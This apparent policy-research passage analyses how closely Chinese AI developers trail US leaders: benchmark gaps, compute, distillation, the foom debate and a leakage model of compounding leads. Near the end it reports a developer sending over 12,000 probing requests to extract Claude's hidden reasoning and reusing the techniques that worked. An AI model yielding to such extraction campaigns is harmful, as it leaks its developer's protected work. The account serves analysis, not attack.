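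### What the tests leave out

GLM-5.2 scored almost as high as the best American models on some of CAISI's tests and far below them on others. The table shows the percentage scores of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public mathematics problems) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
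| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (private programming tasks) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (public hacking tasks) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard programming tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

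Developers can raise a model's score more than its general ability by training on published questions or very similar ones. But the contrast in the table doesn't prove that Z.ai did this. The mathematics problems had become too easy to separate the best models, while PortBench was still hard. GLM-5.2 also trailed badly on ExploitBench, even though that test is public.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private questions more weight in its index to prevent gaming, and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it. By late October, private datasets made up most of the index. Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the changed index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That gap isn't comparable to the one in June, when GLM-5.2 trailed the leader by 9 points on an older version of the index.

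A single test can give a very different impression. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes an October Bloomberg Intelligence report that found the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on the LiveBench test, compared with 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Converting that difference into months would require knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising. Only three of the top 15 models on the test were Chinese.

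Testers can also compare only the models they have access to. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5, the stronger of the two and on general sale, by 19 points. It trailed Mythos Preview, which wasn't on general sale, by 36 points. A comparison of only the models on general sale would have missed nearly half of the 36-point gap. Even CAISI's figures leave out any stronger model that a developer was using only for its own research.

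Even the broad indexes leave a lot of uncertainty about individual models. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the likely range for Kimi K2.6 was 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

### How long a follower with a tenth of the compute would wait

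MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. If they spent equal amounts, each spent less than a twentieth as much as Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

A follower can make up for a shortage of compute by waiting, because better methods and data keep reducing the amount that a given capability requires. If the amount falls by a factor of r each year and the follower's compute stays constant, the earlier formula for the lag becomes, with k still standing for the leader's compute divided by the follower's,

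wait in months = 12 × ln k / ln r

Estimates of r vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes r nearly 3. A later Epoch AI estimate is about 6. A December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives rates of 16 and 60.

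In the table, k is 10. The third column holds the follower's compute constant. The last column triples it each year, an invented rate, so r × 3 replaces r in the formula.

| r | Source | Wait with constant compute | Wait if compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 25 months | 13 months |
| 6 | Epoch AI | 15 months | 10 months |
| 16 | MIRI, lower rate | 10 months | 7 months |
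| 60 | MIRI, higher rate | 7 months | 5 months |

The measured lags of three to eight months are much shorter than the waits at the two lower rates. But the higher rates already include the effect of copying, because they come from observing how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones, and some developers of those later models had used published methods or a stronger model's outputs. The short lags therefore don't show that the true rate is about 60 and that followers hardly need to copy anything. Using a rate measured this way to explain the lag without copying is circular, and adding a separate saving from distillation would count that saving twice.

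The rate from Ho and colleagues probably reflects less distillation, because their data stop in 2023. It still reflects the spread of published methods between developers.

One pair of models shows how far off such a calculation can be. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148.2 on the ECI against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. If Moonshot had closed that elevenfold gap just by waiting, r would have been about 170.

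OpenAI probably used more compute than GPT-5's score required. Developers with similar budgets can get very different results. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, yet it scored slightly lower. Moonshot may also have benefited from copying, since Anthropic accuses it of training on Claude's outputs.

The waiting times would also change if the compute gap changed. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building very large data centres while export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy. Tang Jie, identified as Z.ai's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

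### What followers still have to pay for

Much of the compute shortage is a shortage of advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin chip reaches 50 quadrillion when running a finished model. The Huawei chip also has half the memory. A developer could in principle use many more of the weaker chips, but connecting and programming them adds to the cost. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring to train on Western chips for at least the next few years.

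China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes inefficient chips more affordable to run. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that more electricity can make up for the lack of advanced chips and memory. Chinese developers also rent computing power in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on such rentals, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed new models as a result. If so, Z.ai lacked computing power, which it could not have replaced by training on text from Claude.

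Followers also have to run their own experiments, as MiniMax and Z.ai do. A shortage of chips limits this work because researchers may have to wait to test promising ideas. Staff numbers also limit it, and Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

RL adds another expense, because a leader's answers can't replace training environments. Epoch AI expects that followers will have to build these and do the RL themselves. Environments are easier to get than chips, since followers can hire people to write tasks or use ones that others have published. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Cloutier and colleagues' study, that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. A strong base model therefore saves a follower a smaller share of the work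 than it used to.

Training also takes time. If a training run takes three months, a follower that waits for the leader's release before starting and catches up four months after it has one month to study the model, choose a method, prepare the data and finish post-training. Followers that catch up in four months therefore probably started their main runs before the release and used what they learned from it in the later stages of training.

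Finally, a follower needs the complementary assets that Azoulay and colleagues consider important, such as customers and the means to serve them. Copying can help a follower attract customers, because a cheaper model doesn't have to match the leader's to be worth buying. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated an average cost of $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, at advertised prices. Cloutier and colleagues think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the programming and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. But serving more customers worsens a follower's shortage of chips.

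Epoch AI concludes that followers with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't fully make up the difference. It sees no clear reason for them to discover new methods faster than leaders, and it expects only distillation to help them much more than it helps leaders. With the threefold saving from distillation assumed earlier, a follower with constant compute would still have to wait 13 months instead of 25 at Ho and colleagues' rate.

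This conclusion is tentative. Epoch AI describes its evidence as limited and says that a large algorithmic breakthrough could prove the conclusion wrong. The conclusion also applies only to broad ability, since narrow skills are much cheaper to copy. A developer with little compute today may have more later, particularly if China learns to produce better chips.

### Whether growing complexity makes copying dearer

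Military technology offers a reason to expect followers' costs to rise. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it used to be, contrary to the common view that latecomers can catch up easily by using the leader's research for free. A modern fighter jet has so many interacting parts that a small change to one can cause unexpected problems in others. Much of the knowledge needed to solve such problems lies in the experience of the organisations that built earlier aircraft, so an imitator with stolen plans may still fail.

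They compare two rivalries. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships fairly quickly, partly because its civilian industry already had many of the necessary skills. China has had much more difficulty imitating American stealth fighters, despite the help of modern communications, global trade and cyber-espionage.

A frontier model resembles the fighter in some ways, since the many settings of a large training run also affect one another. The most advanced chips may fit Gilli and Gilli's argument even better, since China has spent years trying to reproduce them. GLM-5.2's results also fit the argument to some extent. It trailed by more on AISI's 32-step attack than on short tasks, as one would expect if complicated abilities were harder to copy. AISI's doubts about that comparison apply here too.

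But nothing like distillation exists for fighter aircraft, and copying one means manufacturing every part again. Anyone can copy a model's published weights for almost nothing and get the results of all the complicated work behind them. Complexity protects a leader less when somebody else gives away a finished product that is nearly as good.

The measured lags don't establish whether complexity is making imitation harder. If it were doing so rapidly, followers should be falling steadily further behind, and the tests show no clear trend of that kind. But Gilli and Gilli's argument is mainly about difficulty and cost, and followers could stay four months behind every year while paying more each time to do it.

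The compute followers use for final training runs has risen only modestly so far. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 45% more compute to train than R1, which DeepSeek had released a year earlier. If followers' costs have risen much faster than that, the increase must be in experiments, staff, data and RL environments, but followers don't publish enough about their spending on these to confirm it.

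## Whether copying keeps up if AI does the research

Followers have stayed within months of the leader while people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, the leader may make discoveries much faster, and followers will stay close only if they also learn and innovate faster.

### The dispute over a runaway project

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, argued in late 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code might use each improvement to find the next. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining a fast increase as one that takes weeks or hours. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly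 powerful at less than 1%, and believed Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to build better ones. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his skilled team worked on this for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

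Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that works in secret cuts itself off from most of these insights. But Engelbart showed his work to the public and ran short of money, so his failure is weak evidence about how a rich company that keeps its discoveries to itself would do.

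Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead shrinks if information leaks or competitors share technical standards, and grows if past wins make future ones easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. He observed that one early form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated. He attributed this change mainly to information leaking more easily.

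Yudkowsky replied that improvements would not spread easily from one AI system to another because the systems were so different. Two programs that had each learned about apples would store that knowledge in incompatible forms. Developers in 2008 could share data, but they couldn't buy what another program had learned and plug it into their own. An AI's changes to its own code would be just as hard to pass on, so they would mostly benefit the AI that made them.

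Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible versions and then settle on a standard one. Groups that share a standard can build on each other's improvements, and they usually beat loners who start from scratch.

AI developers have since converged much as Hanson expected. Most leading language models are versions of the Transformer, and distillation lets one model learn from another's text even if the two have different designs. Hanson was less accurate in dismissing the idea that developers could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Pre-training is fairly close to doing this, although much of the data is human writing, which he did think an AI would have to draw on.

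In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson later described the view he rejected as one in which a cheap, unnoticed AI could, in as little as a weekend, become able to take over the world. Today's leading AI companies are well known and use enormous amounts of expensive computing power, but one of them could still pull away if its AI systems made discoveries faster than rivals could learn about them.

### Why countries catch up and chimpanzees did not

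Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asked why the most advanced economy doesn't keep pulling further ahead if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced.

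The ancestors of humans did keep pulling further ahead of chimpanzees. Their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees couldn't catch up by copying. The two examples suggest that a lead keeps growing if each advance makes the next one easier and rivals can't learn from those advances.

Yudkowsky then described two extremes for AI. In one, a few secretive projects build incompatible systems, and one finds an improvement that starts rapid self-improvement. In the other, many projects build similar systems and earn more by selling an innovation to everyone than by keeping it. He thought the first more likely, mainly because he expected self-improvement to bring very large returns. But he took the second more seriously because he accepted that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms. AI in 2026 has features of both. The leading models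 are similar in design and most are on sale, but there are few leading developers, and they publish less than they used to.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a rival only seven days behind could be hopelessly outclassed if the leader made most of its progress in those seven days. The rival might have reached the same point a week later, but by then the leader could have stopped it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes it as capabilities so far beyond any competitor's that whoever controls them can prevent others from catching up and permanently shape the future. A short lag therefore protects the follower only if the leader is moving slowly enough. If the leader's rapid advance takes ten years, a follower three months behind will go through nearly all of it at the same time, but if it takes two months, the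 leader will have finished before the follower starts.

### Simulating a lead that never stops growing

*Decisive Economic Advantage* applies Bostrom's idea to income. It describes how earlier leads, such as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, eventually eroded, and considers what could make an AI lead different. It models a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions, and treats a lead as decisive if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing.

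Between 40% and 60% of the simulations reached this point, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted. In 96% of those, better AI was speeding up further AI progress. Only 82 of the 4,000 simulations got there without this effect, nearly all through the hardware moat described earlier. These percentages show how many combinations of assumptions led to a decisive lead. They aren't estimates of how likely one is, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

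When AI sped up its own progress, a decisive lead took a median of about ten years to emerge, although in some simulations it took only three. Without this effect, the median was about 14.5 years. In another test, the follower tried to slow the leader's research and limit its growth once the leader earned five times as much. This prevented a decisive lead in more than 90% of the cases driven by accumulated investment, but in only 12% of those driven by self-improving AI. Weaker action worked better than stronger action if it came earlier, because the lead had less time to compound.

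### Selling the tool that does the research

Anthropic uses the idea of a compounding lead to argue for tighter export controls. Its *2028* paper says that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this loop will tighten as models do more of the research. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, America has secured a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese developers are close to parity, partly because they kept using American models for their own research.

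The near-parity scenario points to a weakness in the argument that a research lead compounds. Suppose a leader uses model A to help build model B, uses B to help build C, and then sells access to C. A follower could use C to help build model D without having paid to develop A or B. The leader would have paid to develop a better research tool that both companies could then use.

This works only if the leader sells a model as good at research as the one it uses itself. It could instead sell a weaker general model, a model that is very good at a few tasks, or products that its AI has designed. It could also limit how much each customer can use the model, since research may require heavy use. None of these precautions would help if someone stole the weights. The follower also needs enough compute to run the experiments C suggests and to train D.

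### A simple model of leakage

In 1966, the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that the further people are behind the technological frontier, the faster they improve, because they have more to learn. A model based on this idea can show how faster research affects the gap and the lag.

Let a developer's level be its compute efficiency. If the leader's level is twice the follower's, the follower needs twice as much compute to get the same result. G is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, and it changes over time as follows:

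dG/dt = (gL − gF) − kG

Here gL and gF are how much each developer's own research adds to the logarithm of its level per year, and k is the leakage rate. The leader's faster research widens the gap, while leakage narrows it. If k is 1 per year and both developers' research is equally fast, leakage halves G in about eight months.

The gap settles when the two effects balance:

G = (gL − gF) / k

The follower is then improving as fast as the leader, and its lag in years is

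lag = G / gL

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates. In the base case, the leader's level triples each year, so gL is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. The follower's own research produces half that growth, 0.55, and k is 1. G therefore settles at 0.55, so the leader's level is about 1.7 times (e^0.55) the follower's. The lag is 0.55 / 1.10, or half a year.

| Illustration | gL | gF | k | Leader's level compared with follower's | Lag |
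|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| Leader's research four times faster | 4.39 | 0.55 | 1 | 47 times | 10.5 months |
| Both developers' research four times faster | 4.39 | 2.20 | 1 | 9 times | 6 months |
| Both developers' research and leakage four times faster | 4.39 | 2.20 | 4 | 1.7 times | 1.5 months |

If both developers' research speeds up but leakage doesn't, the lag stays at six months. The gap grows from 1.7 times to 9 times, because the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in two years.

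The formulas also put a limit on the lag. Combining them gives

lag = (1 − gF / gL) / k

so the lag can't be longer than 1 / k. If k is 1, the follower stays within a year of the leader even if it does no useful research of its own. There is no such limit on the gap, which can become as large as the leader's progress in that year allows.

If only the leader's research speeds up fourfold, k has to rise to 1.75 to keep the lag at six months, and to 7 to keep the gap at 1.7 times. Keeping the gap constant is much harder than keeping the lag constant, because rivals would have to learn from the leader seven times as fast as before.

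The gap takes time to reach the values in the table. If the leader's research became four times faster overnight, the gap would be 3.6-fold after three months, about 14-fold after a year and eventually 47-fold. The gap in the first year could therefore be a misleading guide to its final size.

### When the gap does not settle

In the model, a follower learns faster the further behind it falls, but there may be a limit to how much a real follower can absorb. It might not understand discoveries that build on years of work it hasn't seen, or might lack the compute to test them.

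Suppose that leakage can raise the follower's level at most 20-fold a year. This limit makes no difference in the base case, but if the leader's research becomes four times faster, the leader's level rises 81-fold each year, while the follower's rises at most about 35-fold from its own research and leakage combined. The gap then grows about 2.3-fold every year and never settles, as in the simulations that produced a decisive economic lead.

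The effect of automation is also hard to predict because nobody has measured k. A six-month lag today fits the base case, in which the follower relies on leakage, but it also fits a follower whose own research is 90% as fast as the leader's and that learns very little from the leader, with a k of only 0.2. If the leader's research became four times faster and the follower's didn't, the gap after one year would be about 14 times in the first case and 34 times in the second. In the long run, the lags would approach 10.5 months and nearly four years, respectively.

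A follower that stays close mainly through its own work may therefore be more vulnerable to a sudden acceleration than one that copies a lot. But this holds only if copying still works and the innovative follower can't automate its own research. An innovative follower seems more likely to automate its research than one that has always relied on copying.

The model also leaves out the leader's advantage in compute. This advantage matters more when AI does the research, because a developer's chips then determine how many AI researchers it can run as well as how many experiments.

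### How much AI has sped up research so far

Automation has not yet produced an acceleration as large as the fourfold one in the illustrations. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains leading developers get from using AI in their research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected this to change within a few years. If it does, the capability gap could grow even if the difference in compute stays the same.

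The share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with little supervision rose from 1% to 26%. This suggests that automation is spreading quickly through the company, but it doesn't show how much faster the company's models are improving.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI completed 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual pace. The research would take 74% as long, so it would go about 35% faster. The actual speedup could be higher if AI also helps people with the rest, or does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. It could be lower if people spend time checking the results or if experiments have to wait for chips.

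If the leader in the base case became 35% faster and the follower didn't, the gap would rise from 1.7 to 2.5 times, and the lag from six months to about seven and a half. Such a change would be hard to detect with existing tests, which give estimates of the best followers' lag ranging from three to eight months. The lack of a clear upward trend in the lag is therefore good evidence against a very large acceleration by the leaders alone, but not against a modest one.

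GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20%, which gives the company more computing power for other work. But this is a single saving, and a lead compounds only if such improvements keep coming and each makes the next one easier to find.

### Why leakage might slow down

If the leader keeps its best models for its own research, rivals can't learn from the models' outputs, and their discoveries may never appear in a product. If half the leakage in the base case came from products and the leader stopped selling its best models, k would fall to 0.5, the gap would rise to 3 times and the lag to 12 months, even if the leader's research became no faster.

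Automation could also leave departing employees knowing less, since a manager who oversees hundreds of AI systems doing research may know that a method works but not how to reproduce it. Copies of an AI system don't change employers or trade know-how with engineers at other companies, as the steelmakers in von Hippel's study did. Fewer people would probably need to know the leader's most valuable results, which would make those results easier to keep secret.

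But AIs that do research might leave better records than human researchers do. They have to write down what they learn for other copies to use it, so know-how that used to be tacit could end up in files. An intruder who stole those files might learn more than from a similar theft today. Automation could therefore reduce ordinary leakage while making theft more damaging.

Training time also limits copying, since even a follower that knows everything the leader knows may need three months for its own training run. In those three months, the leader's level rises by about a third at the base-case pace, or triples if its research is four times faster.

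A follower that learned everything at the model's release and then had to complete a three-month run therefore couldn't achieve the lag of a month and a half in the last row of the table. The lag could be shorter than three months if the follower heard about a method before the leader had finished using it, could add the method during post-training, or had shorter training runs. Long runs also slow the leader, which has to wait for its own models, so they make a fourfold acceleration harder to achieve.

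### Why leakage might speed up

Followers can use AI researchers to copy as well as to invent. The RoseTTAFold team spent months working out what DeepMind's outline had left out. For a similar task, AI systems could read every relevant paper, suggest ways to fill in the missing details and test many of them at once. In Nelson and Phelps's theory, a country takes up new technology faster when its workers are better educated. A cheap supply of capable AI researchers could have a similar effect on a follower, raising both k and gF.

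Some followers already seem to be using the leaders' models for AI research. In its September report, Anthropic says that Alibaba's research with Claude included work on model architecture. Z.ai had Claude write training tasks with solutions and tests, and score its training data. SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation programme and to start and monitor training runs.

Alibaba could therefore gain from Claude even without training a model on its answers. If Claude helps Alibaba's engineers build a better training environment, they can reuse it for many later models. Such help may also be harder to block than distillation, because a request to fix training software can look like any other customer's programming work.

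Automation can also help a follower find gaps in the leader's defences. Anthropic describes one developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to try to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

These examples come from Anthropic, which doesn't estimate how much time or money its rivals saved. They show at most that followers use a leader's model for research tasks, not that it makes their research as fast as the leader's. The campaigns also reached only models on general sale, so the followers had no access to any stronger models Anthropic was using internally.

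Suppose, in the leakage model, that the leader's internal AI makes its research four times faster, while the AI it sells makes the follower's research only twice as fast. With k still at 1, the gap settles at 27 times and the lag at nine months. Without the AI the leader sells, the gap would be 47 times. It could fall to 9 times if the follower had access to the internal AI and enough chips to make full use of it.

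Chinese developers probably wouldn't have enough compute. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If research compute were divided in the same proportion, Chinese developers could run only about one copy of an equally good AI researcher for every 11 run in America. Their research wouldn't necessarily be 11 times slower, since extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. But Chinese developers would also have fewer chips for testing ideas, including those they had copied.
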